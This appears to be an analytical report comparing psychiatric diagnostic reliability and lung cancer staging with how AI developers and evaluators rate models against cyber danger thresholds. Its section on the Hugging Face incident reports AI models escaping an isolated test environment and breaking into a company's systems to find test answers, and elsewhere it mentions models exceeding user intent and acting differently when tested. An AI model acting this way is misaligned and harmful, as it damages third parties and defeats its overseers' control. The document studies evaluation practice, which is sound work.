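If two doctors each diagnose schizophrenia in a tenth of a clinic's patients, a kappa of 0.46 means that they agree about roughly 90 per cent of the patients, but that the second doctor confirms only about half of the first one's schizophrenia diagnoses. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the journal that published the trials, uses the same example but puts the agreement at 85 per cent. By the formula above, that would be a kappa of only about 0.17.

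The fall from 0.81 to 0.46 does not show that the criteria got worse. The best evidence is depression, whose criteria had not changed since DSM-IV. For generalised anxiety disorder, Regier and colleagues compared the old criteria with the proposed ones and found about equally low agreement with both. They mainly blame the mixture of conditions in real patients. If one clinician diagnoses four disorders, including post-traumatic stress, and another attributes all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress, they disagree on the other three. That would also explain why agreement on depression was so low in the trials and so high in the 2026 survey, where the doctors read a single, fairly typical case.

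Agreement also varied between centres that used the same criteria. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. For mild neurocognitive disorder, it was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. Reliability therefore depends on the assessors and the cases as well as the criteria. An AI developer whose staff agree on a level could not assume that an outside team would agree with them.

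### The dispute over what counts as good agreement

The labels used to describe these numbers also changed. In the 1970s, Spitzer and Fleiss considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory. In January 2012, before the DSM-5 results were out, members of the DSM-5 team proposed a more lenient scale, and the published trials used a variant of it.

| Kappa | Earlier standard | DSM-5 team's proposal, 2012 | DSM-5 trials as published, 2013 |
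|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Good if above 0.7 | "Cause for celebration" | Very good |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Below good | A realistic goal | Good |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Poor | Acceptable | Questionable |
| Below 0.2 | Poor | Not named | Unacceptable |

The value for schizophrenia, 0.46, would have disappointed the DSM-III team, but the DSM-5 team classed it as good. The 2026 survey's 0.48 would also count as good on the DSM-5 scale, although Boberg and colleagues, following Krippendorff's convention, called it poor. The DSM-5 team did tighten its wording at the bottom of the scale, where depression's 0.28 would have been acceptable under the proposal but was called questionable in the results.

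Spitzer and two colleagues from the earlier era objected in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (Spitzer, Williams and Endicott, 2012). They pointed out that the DSM-III trials had reached a kappa of 0.66 among patients who had two separate interviews, the group most like the DSM-5 sample. They took this as evidence that ordinary clinicians could reach 0.6, so anything lower was a cause for concern. They also disputed the comparison with the rest of medicine. The DSM-5 team had cited three studies of physical examinations with kappas averaging around 0.4, but one of those studies, on skin infections in children, had described its own kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 as poor.

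The DSM-5 team replied to Spitzer, Williams and Endicott that its own trials were a harder test. In the DSM-III trials, it wrote, clinicians could choose which patients to assess, and the organisers trusted the two clinicians to work independently and report everything. Both weaknesses tend to inflate kappa. The samples were also small. Only three diagnostic groups had 25 or more cases, and four kappas of 1.00 were based on three cases or fewer. The team also argued that the standard for kappa should reflect how reliable useful diagnoses are in practice, and that Fleiss had set his standard when few people had any experience of kappa.

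The team was probably right that the older figures were too high, although its accounts of the DSM-III sampling do not quite match. The reply says clinicians chose their patients, while Regier and colleagues describe a random sample. Test-retest interviews alone cannot explain the gap, because most of the DSM-III patients had them too. A harder test explains a low score but does not make the diagnosis any more dependable for the patient, and Spitzer and his colleagues had the better argument on that point. A doctor who prescribes after a single interview needs to know how often a second doctor would disagree, whatever the usual figure is in medicine. The editorial on the trials estimates that about a third of patients in a general psychiatric practice may not get a reliable diagnosis from one interview, and recommends continuing to reassess them.

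### Why two teams can rate one AI model differently

An AI evaluation depends on the assessor at least as much as a psychiatric interview does. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into drawing out a system's best performance, for example by rewording instructions, allowing repeated attempts or building software around the model so that it can plan and check its work. A model that fails for one team may succeed for another that tries harder. Success therefore proves that the model can do the task, but failure may only mean that nobody found the right approach.

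Tools and computing budgets have similar effects. A model with internet access can look up a technique that it would otherwise have to work out, and a model with a larger budget can keep trying for longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, states a budget when it estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. Its February 2026 estimates, reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, assume a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Another team using a different limit could get a different estimate even if neither team made a mistake.

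Assessors who use different tests can reach very different conclusions about the same model. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. The security company Irregular tested the same model on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63 per cent on easy challenges, 30 per cent on medium ones and 39 per cent on hard ones, with none of the "elite" challenges solved. A reader who saw only the ExploitBench score might conclude that the model could break into anything, which Irregular's results contradict. The model also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the people who graded the challenges may have misjudged which are difficult for a model.

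Evaluators often use another AI model to judge the answers. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) varied only the instructions to this judge. Across 12 versions, the share of one model's responses that the judge rated harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, and much of the variation came from rewording alone. *FUSE* (2026), which covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, compared different judges on the same answers. On how well a model resisted misuse, four of five alternative judges ranked answers much as the main judge did, with correlations above 0.79. On how harmful the answers were, the correlations fell to between 0.42 and 0.58. These figures are correlations rather than kappas, but they show weaker agreement on harmfulness, the question a danger threshold depends on.

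Two teams with the same scores may assign different levels. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber offence if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Assessors must decide how many systems count as "many", how secure a "hardened" system is, and which level to assign when they are unsure. In August 2026, on the basis of preliminary tests, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical. A company that required positive proof could have rated the model High on the same results.

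A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) acknowledges.

### The missing agreement study

No published study seems to have asked independent teams to assign a capability level to the same set of models without seeing one another's results, so there is no kappa for any developer's danger thresholds. Several projects have come close to doing this.

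The international network of government AI safety institutes published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found none published later. The third tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and the European Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran its cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). The members wanted to learn how to test agents, not to rate particular models. In 2026 the institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly tested whether agents leak sensitive data, and they warned that automated and human assessors might disagree (Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute, 2026). The two institutes had agreed on the main features of the test beforehand, which is sensible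 for joint work but made the exercise unsuitable for finding out whether two teams working separately would reach the same answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), each company used its own internal tests, so the exercise did not compare two ratings on one scale. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), two analysts worked independently, but they rated how well developers had reported their chemical and biological tests, not the models. Even with a detailed rubric, they found some subjective judgement unavoidable. They settled their differences in meetings and, in a few cases, by majority vote.

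*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to a reliability trial. It sorts AI agents into eight levels by how well developers have engineered them, not by how capable or dangerous they are, and uses language models as judges. When the judges saw the same evidence a second time, 27 of 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed. Psychiatry has the same two kinds of trial. In one, clinicians rate the same interview and can disagree only about how to interpret it. In the other, they interview the patient separately and may also hear different things.

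*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also supports this, comparing four automated methods that each scored the same 2,160 attempts at a task. One AI judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2 per cent of attempts, but the least consistent pair of methods reported agreed on only 56.2 per cent. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. A developer that reruns its own evaluation and gets the same level has therefore learned rather little about what another team would find, particularly if that team chose its own tests.

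### The UK tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a rare outside check on a developer's rating. OpenAI had rated both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cyber offence. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how the two models performed on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had built to be difficult. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, and security experts had reviewed its design.

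GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If the institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes as failures.

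The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the condition about carrying out a novel attack from start to finish. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models can move through a secure network, but weaker evidence that they can get into one. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The error affects the comparison between models less, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed.

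Developers make such errors too. In September OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because of a misconfiguration. A second team is useful partly because it is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first.

Other features of the test could have raised or lowered the result. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring what the models can do but does not show what the public could do with them. Nobody was defending the network, which made the task easier than a real attack. But the models had no internet access, and the institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because further elicitation might have revealed more capability. It also thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, tokens or different prompting.

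This is a much weaker test of reliability than the DSM-5 trials. The institute published after OpenAI had announced both ratings, and it checked its results against OpenAI's definition instead of assigning a level without knowing OpenAI's answer. If breaking into Zero Energy counts as Critical and failing counts as a lower level, the two assessors agreed on all three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. That gives a kappa of 1.00, but from only three cases, and the perfect scores in the DSM-III trials also came from very few cases.

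## Whether levels predict outcomes

OpenAI and the AI Security Institute agree that GPT-6 Astra is Critical, but their agreement is useful only if Critical models are more dangerous than the rest. Oncology has the best-developed methods for testing this kind of validity.

### How researchers test a set of stages

In a good staging system, patients in the same stage survive for similar lengths of time, even if they have different combinations of T, N and M. Survival differs clearly between stages and gets worse with each higher stage. Patients are also spread fairly evenly across the stages. If 97 per cent of patients were in stage I, most of them would learn very little from their stage, however well the system sorted the rest. Groome and colleagues set out criteria of this kind in 2001, when they compared staging systems for mouth cancer.

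A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose five-year survival is 55 per cent in stage II and 10 per cent in stage IV. Stage III contains two equally large groups, one with 60 per cent survival and the other with 20 per cent. Its average is 40 per cent, so the stages are in the right order. But the first group has higher survival than stage II, so its patients are probably in the wrong stage.

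Researchers use a few standard statistics for these tests. A Kaplan–Meier curve shows the share of patients still alive at each point in time, and can include people whose follow-up ended early. A hazard ratio compares the death rates of two groups, often after adjusting for age and other differences. At a ratio of 0.5, patients in the first group die at half the rate of those in the second. The concordance index, or C-index, is the share of patient pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk died first. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

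### The data behind the ninth lung edition

*IASLC Lung Cancer Staging Project* (Asamura, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) describes the new database that the lung committee built for the ninth edition. It holds 124,581 cases from January 2011 to December 2019, of which 87,043 remained after the committee removed incomplete records. About 60 per cent of these were invasive adenocarcinomas and 18 per cent were squamous cell carcinomas, the two most common types. Only about half the patients had both a clinical stage, which doctors assign before treatment, and a pathological stage, which depends on what a pathologist finds after surgery.

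The cases came from some parts of the world far more than others:

| Region | Share of the 124,581 cases |
|---|---|
| Asia and Australia | 56.0% |
| Europe | 24.7% |
| North America | 15.7% |
| South and Central America | 3.4% |
| Africa and the Middle East | 0.1% |

Africa and the Middle East together supplied fewer than 200 patients. The stages may well work there too, since a larger tumour means a worse prognosis anywhere, but this database provides little evidence of this. Geography had already affected the eighth edition, when the committee did not adopt a finer division of lymph node disease partly because the available node data came mostly from Japan (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Validation of IASLC 9th edition TNM classification for lung cancer*).

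The *International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer Lung Cancer Staging Project* analysed 76,518 patients for the stage groups, of whom 58,193 had a clinical stage and 39,192 a pathological one. Besides the partitioning method described earlier, the analysts used regression to adjust for other differences between patients. They also considered whether each difference in survival was large enough to matter to a doctor, since even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a sample this big. The proposed stages had a consistent order and separated patients by survival.

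These results are strong evidence, but the committee chose the groups from the same database. Any grouping will tend to fit the patients whose data were used to define it, so it is important to check the groups on patients from outside the database.

### Outside checks and the T1N2a dispute

Son and colleagues applied both editions to 4,029 patients who had surgery at one South Korean hospital between 2004 and 2020. The new edition separated stages IIA and IIB in overall survival, while the old one did not. But the C-index for survival rose only from 0.778 to 0.779, or one more correctly ordered pair of patients per thousand. For recurrence it rose from 0.765 to 0.769.

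A small gain was probably all that anyone could expect, because only about 8 per cent of the patients changed stage and the models also included age, smoking and other factors that stayed the same. A revision can matter a good deal to the patients it reclassifies and still barely change the average over all patients.

The most disputed change moved small tumours with cancer in one group of nodes in the middle of the chest (T1 N2a) from stage IIIA to IIB. *Validation for revision of the stage IIIA(T1N2) in the forthcoming ninth edition* tested the change at a hospital in mainland China, using 224 patients in the new stage IIB and 227 in IIIA. The analysts split the T1 N2a patients into 66 who also had cancer in nodes nearer the lung and 38 who did not, which suggests that in those 38 the cancer had skipped the nearer nodes.

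| Patients in the new stage IIB | Number | Alive at five years | Alive without recurrence at five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 N2a, nearer nodes clear | 38 | 73.0% | 65.5% |
| T1 N2a, nearer nodes also affected | 66 | 59.5% | 35.5% |
| Rest of stage IIB | 120 | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The middle group did about as well as stage IIIA patients, so the study recommends returning it to IIIA. It warns that doctors who see "IIB" on the chart may choose milder treatment and less frequent check-ups than these patients need.

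The evidence on recurrence is better than the evidence on survival. Survival did not differ significantly across the three groups (p = 0.078). The difference became significant only after the analysts combined the first and third groups, which they did after seeing that the two had similar results. Merging groups in this way makes a significant difference easier to find. Son and colleagues found the same pattern in South Korea. Patients whose cancer had skipped the nearer nodes had fewer recurrences than those whose cancer had not, but did not live significantly longer. The researchers add that doctors would find it hard to make this distinction before surgery.

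Sassorossi, Chiappetta and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the 9th Edition of the TNM Classification*, tested the new stages on 291 surgical patients with affected nodes from eight centres in Italy and France. Recurrence differed significantly between stages IIB, IIIA and IIIB. Overall survival did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), although in the two stages with the most patients, estimated five-year survival was higher for IIB (71 per cent) than for IIIA (58 per cent), as expected. Within IIB, 42.8 per cent of T1 N2a patients were alive without recurrence after three years, compared with 78.4 per cent of patients with a larger tumour and cancer only in the nearer nodes. Sassorossi and colleagues still support moving T1 N2a to IIB, because overall survival in the two groups was similar.

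Their doubts are about stage IIIB, where survival varied widely between subgroups. But the subgroup with the worst survival had only two patients, and stage IIIB had only 40 in total. Some patients also had surgery only about two years before the study was submitted, so few of them would have died by then. The survival result is therefore weak evidence against the new stages, though it does not support them either.

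Together, these studies suggest that the move to IIB is about right if a stage should predict death, but doubtful for at least some patients if it should predict recurrence. The committee could not have compared death with recurrence, because its database has no information on recurrence. Patients can now live for years after a cancer returns, so the two outcomes may well diverge further.

### A mutation that predicts survival at every stage

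A valid stage can still leave out information related to survival. Carbone, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *The International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer Staging Project*, used the ninth-edition database to study mutations in EGFR, a gene that helps control cell growth. Of 16,497 tumours with an EGFR result, about a third had one of the common mutations. After adjustment for other factors, patients with those mutations died at a lower rate at every stage, with hazard ratios of 0.79 in stage I, 0.71 in stage II, 0.67 in stage III and 0.49 in stage IV.

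Two people with stage IV cancer could therefore have very different prospects. The mutation may make the disease somewhat less aggressive, but treatment probably accounts for much of the gap, since drugs that target EGFR were already widely used for advanced lung cancer when these patients fell ill. That would also explain why the advantage is largest in stage IV. If so, the survival rate for a stage depends partly on which drugs exist, and can change even if the tumours don't. The committee plans to consider treatment and molecular markers for the tenth edition.

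### Validators in psychiatry

Oncologists disagree about whether to judge a cancer stage by how well it predicts survival or recurrence, but both outcomes are clear. Psychiatrists have more outcomes to choose from. A person with depression, for example, may die by suicide, become unemployed, have a second episode or recover fully, and the diagnosis may predict some of these outcomes better than others.

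Two psychiatrists at Washington University, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, proposed a method in 1970, using schizophrenia as their example. Rodríguez Puente (2026), in *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, sets out its five phases:

1. Describe the condition clinically.
2. Look for laboratory findings that go with it.
3. Separate it from other disorders.
4. Follow patients to see whether they have similar outcomes.
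5. Study whether it runs in families.

Robins and Guze expected researchers to repeat this process several times. If half the patients with a diagnosis recovered and half declined, the category probably mixed two conditions, and the researchers would describe it again. They aimed for increasingly uniform groups, much as a staging committee wants patients in one stage to have similar survival.

Kenneth Kendler reworked the scheme in 1980 into eight "validators", or kinds of evidence. Some come from before the illness, such as family history and earlier personality. Others concern the patient's state at diagnosis or what happens later, including whether the diagnosis stays the same and whether treatment helps. The American Psychiatric Association now uses an expanded list of 11 to judge proposed changes to the DSM. It marks six as high priority: family history, biological markers, impairment,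 stability of the diagnosis, course of illness and response to treatment. Rodríguez Puente notes that the association does not explain how it chose the six.

The validators can conflict. Kendler described two ways of dividing schizophrenia into subtypes. The first, by Tsuang and Winokur, was more reliable and did better in follow-up studies. The second, from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, gave diagnoses that were more stable over time and ran more strongly in families. More data might make each finding more certain without showing which subtypes to adopt, since a doctor who wants a prognosis might prefer the first set and a geneticist the second.

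Rodríguez Puente argues that a committee must make a value judgment both to resolve such conflicts and to decide how much evidence is enough to change a diagnosis, because the evidence leaves more than one reasonable option open. He builds on work by Kendler and the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who found no satisfactory rule for either problem. He does not conclude that any judgment is as good as another.

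This seems right, and the lung cancer dispute is a simpler case of the same problem. A committee can't determine from survival curves how much weight to give a recurrence that the patient survives. It can state the weight it used, so that people with different priorities know when to depart from its categories. The psychiatric guidelines fall short of this because they mark six validators as more important without giving reasons.

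### Clinical staging of psychosis

Some psychiatrists have borrowed the idea of stages from cancer medicine. *Applying a clinical staging model in patients affected by schizophrenia spectrum disorder* describes the most widely used model for psychosis, a loss of touch with reality that can involve hallucinations or delusions. Stage 0 covers people at risk who have no symptoms, and stage 1 covers people with mild or non-specific symptoms. Stage 2 is a full disorder, stage 3 is illness that recurs or persists, and stage 4 is severe illness that does not let up.

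The early stages make a prediction that researchers can check, namely how many people will go on to develop a full psychotic disorder. This is called conversion. A model by Carrión and colleagues divides people at high risk into four stages of its own. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, give its conversion rates:

| Stage in Carrión's model | Conversion |
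|---|---|
| 1. Negative symptoms only, such as withdrawal | 6% |
| 2. Moderate, weakened forms of psychotic symptoms | 11% |
| 3. Severe, but still weakened, forms | 28% |
| 4. Schizophrenia-like psychosis | 49% |

The risk rises at every step, as it should in a staging model, and is about eight times as high at the top as at the bottom. The top figure is less impressive than it looks, because *The progress in the field of clinical staging for mental disorders* describes a group in that stage whose hallucinations, delusions or similar symptoms had already reached psychotic intensity. These people were already close to meeting the criteria for a full disorder. About half of those in the top stage still did not convert, so a doctor who treated all of them as future schizophrenia patients would often be wrong.

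Broader definitions of risk give lower rates of progression. *Transdiagnostic prevention in youth mental health, Part II* describes an Australian model whose at-risk group covers depression, bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder as well as psychosis. At the model's stage 1b, young people have distressing symptoms but not a full disorder. Of 1,370 people at this stage, 176 (12.8 per cent) developed a full disorder over a median of 14 months.

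Conversion rates in psychosis clinics also fell as the clinics recruited more widely. This can happen even if the risk at each stage stays the same. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, with 10, 20, 30 and 40 in Carrión's stages 1 to 4. At his rates, about 31 would convert. If the clinic then attracts milder cases and the numbers reverse to 40, 30, 20 and 10, only about 16 would. Reporting each stage's rate separately would show that only the mix of patients had changed. But clinics also treat the people they recruit, and successful treatment lowers the rate too, so a fall in the overall rate could come from milder cases, treatment or both.

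The later stages have had mixed results. *Is it possible to stage schizophrenia?*, a systematic review, includes a study of 258 patients that compared how ill people were at stages 2, 3b, 3c and 4. Only stages 3c and 4 showed adequate validity. In another study, 62 per cent of 770 patients were in the same stage a year later. The review describes this as good stability, but the figure is hard to interpret because a change of stage could mean either that the illness had changed or that one of the two assessments was wrong.

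Psychosis staging has existed for decades, and researchers still dispute both the models and the evidence (van der Gaag, Mei and colleagues, *The Staging Model in Psychosis and Preventive Interventions*, June 2026).

### What an AI level should predict

A danger threshold implies a prediction about harm, but the developer has to choose which harm to check that prediction against. Waiting for a disaster that meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm is not an acceptable way to validate a threshold.

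Developers could instead check whether a model's level predicts its results on new tests. This is easy to do, but a model that does well on one set of artificial exercises will probably do well on another, so agreement between them is weak evidence about what happens outside testing.

The best available outcome is probably smaller incidents and near misses, together with realistic exercises in which evaluators remove a model's safeguards. Recurrence plays a similar role in cancer. It is less serious than death but happens sooner and more often, and Sassorossi and colleagues detected differences in it with only 291 patients. Small incidents are common enough to be counted, though they may be a poor guide to catastrophes, just as recurrence is an imperfect guide to survival.

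The usual tests of a staging system would then apply to AI. One is that models at the same level should pose similar danger, and OpenAI's High rating already looks doubtful by that test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach High for cyber offence, in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol received the same rating that summer, although OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with a model, called the GPT-5.6 models "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability". A security team can't learn much from the rating about which of the two models it is facing.

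### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of what it described as a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's current table of thresholds does not cover hacking, so the case tests the company's judgement about danger rather than a formal level. The case is still useful because outsiders later tried to check that judgement.

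A month after the launch, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early alarm looked excessive. Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on several hacking tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. The lack of attacks is weak evidence about the danger of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had kept the model away from most of the people who might have misused it and had given it to organisations that used it to repair their software.

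*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, looked at capability instead. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the earlier disagreement arose because some evaluators had tested an older version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several benchmarks were also so easy that they could not distinguish strong models from one another.

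Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find new flaws, because no suitable benchmark existed. It used public records from 21 organisations, which showed 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline and 262 per cent more in May. The rise may not be due entirely to the model, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anybody had spent as much on using them. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

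The results for finding flaws and for exploiting them differ, as the results from two psychiatric validators can. An attacker needs both a flaw and a way to exploit it, so a large improvement in either ability could increase the danger. The size of the increase depends on which step had been harder for attackers. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were real and that, if it had been widely released, companies would probably have had to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. Anthropic's caution was reasonable on this evidence, though its claim about finding flaws was less well supported than its claim about exploiting them.

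### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models caused harm outside a test. During an internal evaluation of hacking ability, they escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for public releases to measure the models' full ability.

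OpenAI did not rate GPT-5.6 Sol Critical because, according to the system card, the model had been unable to attack a hardened target from start to finish without help. OpenAI said that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one. Weeks later, models that included GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real company.

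Several outside experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, called this the plain reading but saw room for dispute, because the definition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the standard. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

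That rating may have been correct. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to the unreleased model, an internal research system comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and does not give that model a rating. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure in the UK tests in December also fits a High rating. If so, the incident is mainly evidence about a model with no published level, just as the death of an unstaged patient is little evidence about a cancer staging system. But a scheme that correctly rates the models on sale can still miss a more dangerous one in the laboratory.

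The ratings also left out how likely a model is to do things nobody asked for, and nobody had asked these models to attack Hugging Face. The GPT-5.6 system card had reported, from separate tests on coding tasks, that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended. That tendency did not count towards the cyber rating, though it was probably at least as relevant as ability to what happened in July. Similarly, EGFR mutations are not part of the lung cancer stage but help to predict survival. A developer that wants to predict accidents as well as misuse needs to report both ability and tendency, even if on separate scales.

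Whether the incident counts against OpenAI's thresholds depends, again, on which outcome they are meant to predict. The incident fell far short of the company's definition of severe harm, so it does not show that the thresholds fail to predict disasters. They did badly at predicting whether models can break into a well-defended company, if the rating of GPT-5.6 Sol is a guide to similar models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had changed several of its safety practices by 18 August because of the breach and its finding that Astra might be Critical.

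### How treatment and safeguards hide danger

Doctors treat advanced cancers more aggressively than early ones, which makes survival rates differ less between stages than they would if all patients had the same treatment. Suppose that with surgery alone, 70 per cent of patients in one stage and 50 per cent in the next would survive for five years. If doctors give chemotherapy only to the second group and it raises their survival to 65 per cent, the recorded gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. An analyst might conclude that the two stages hardly differ and merge them. If doctors then stopped giving chemotherapy to the merged group, more patients would die and the gap would return.

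Statisticians call this confounding by treatment, and it affects the lung studies above. In Sassorossi and colleagues' study, further treatment depended on stage, which may be one reason survival differed so little. In the Chinese study, the T1 N2a patients with the worst results were the most likely to receive extra treatment after surgery, so without it they would probably have done even worse. Son and colleagues suspect that differences in who received chemotherapy affected the comparison between stages IB and IIA, which neither edition could clearly separate.

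AI safeguards can have a much larger effect than chemotherapy. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. With the instructions and surrounding software used in the public version of ChatGPT, the rate of these attempts could fall more than a hundredfold.

Suppose a High model would cause 200 incidents a year without safeguards, and a lower-rated model would cause 10. If safeguards cut the High model's incidents by a factor of 100 and the other model has no safeguards, the High model will have two recorded incidents and the other will have 10. Anyone who judged the levels by those records would conclude that they ranked the models in the wrong order, and might argue for removing the safeguards. The hundredfold figure comes from one test of a model's own behaviour, and safeguards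 may work less well against a person determined to get round them, but a much smaller effect could still reverse the order.

Medical researchers can deal with this by adjusting for treatment, or by matching patients who are otherwise alike, as the Chinese study did when it compared 66 of its stage IIB patients with 66 from stage IIIA. They can also run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives a treatment. But they cannot withhold an effective drug from cancer patients just to find out how dangerous the disease is without it.

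AI evaluators can run the same model twice, with and without its safeguards, and measure the difference directly, which no oncologist can do with a patient. This is the best way either field has to control for confounding, and a developer that publishes a level could publish both results beside it. The method can be dangerous, though. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running without their usual safeguards in this kind of test.

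## How revised editions change which cases fall in which level

Treatment is one reason survival by stage can mislead. Another is that the kind of patient in each stage can change. Better scans or a new edition can move people from one stage to another even though their cancer has not changed, which oncologists call stage migration. It can make survival look better in every stage, or worse in some, without affecting how long anyone lives.

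### Feinstein's lung cancer patients

Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985), in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, compared lung cancer patients treated in 1977 with patients treated between 1953 and 1964. Survival was higher among the 1977 patients in every stage, but the difference can't all be credited to better treatment, because newer scans had changed how patients were staged. The scans found small deposits of cancer that caused no symptoms and that a doctor in 1955 would have missed, so patients who would once have been put in an early stage were put in a late one.

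Patients whom newer scans moved from an early stage to a late one did worse than other early-stage patients but better than most late-stage patients, so moving them raised survival in both stages. When Feinstein and colleagues grouped patients from before and after the newer scans by symptoms, which do not depend on scanners, survival was similar. They named the effect after a joke attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, that people who left Oklahoma for California in the 1930s raised the average intelligence of both states.

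In an invented example, seven patients have the survival times below, in years. A new scan then finds a hidden cancer deposit in the patient who will live for four years, and the doctor moves that patient from early to late stage.

| | Early stage | Average | Late stage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 10, 9, 8, 4 | 7.75 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
| After the scan | 10, 9, 8 | 9 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.5 |

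Both averages rise, although no patient lives longer. The average for all seven patients stays at about 5.3 years. This happens whenever the survival time of the patient who moves is between the two groups' averages before the move. Here, that patient's survival time is four years, and the averages were 2 and 7.75 years.

Scans can also inflate recorded survival by finding cancer earlier, because researchers count survival from the date of diagnosis. If a man will die in 1980 regardless of treatment, finding his cancer in 1976 instead of 1978 adds two years to his recorded survival. Unlike stage migration, this "zero-time shift" also raises the average for all patients together. Both effects raised the survival figures for the 1977 patients. *The Nation* (1985), a Los Angeles Times news brief on the Yale study, reported that some of the apparent progress against cancer might be "statistical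 mirages".

Feinstein's group later measured stage migration on its own, by staging the same lung cancer patients twice. The first stage used only the older kinds of test, and the second used everything the doctors knew. Testa, Nahum and colleagues (1999), in *The «Will Rogers Effect» on Stage Grading*, give the results. With three stages, 15 per cent of patients moved from stage I or II into stage III, and the share alive after six months changed as follows:

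| Stage | Older tests only | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| I | 83% | 89% |
| II | 61% | 62% |
| III | 39% | 44% |

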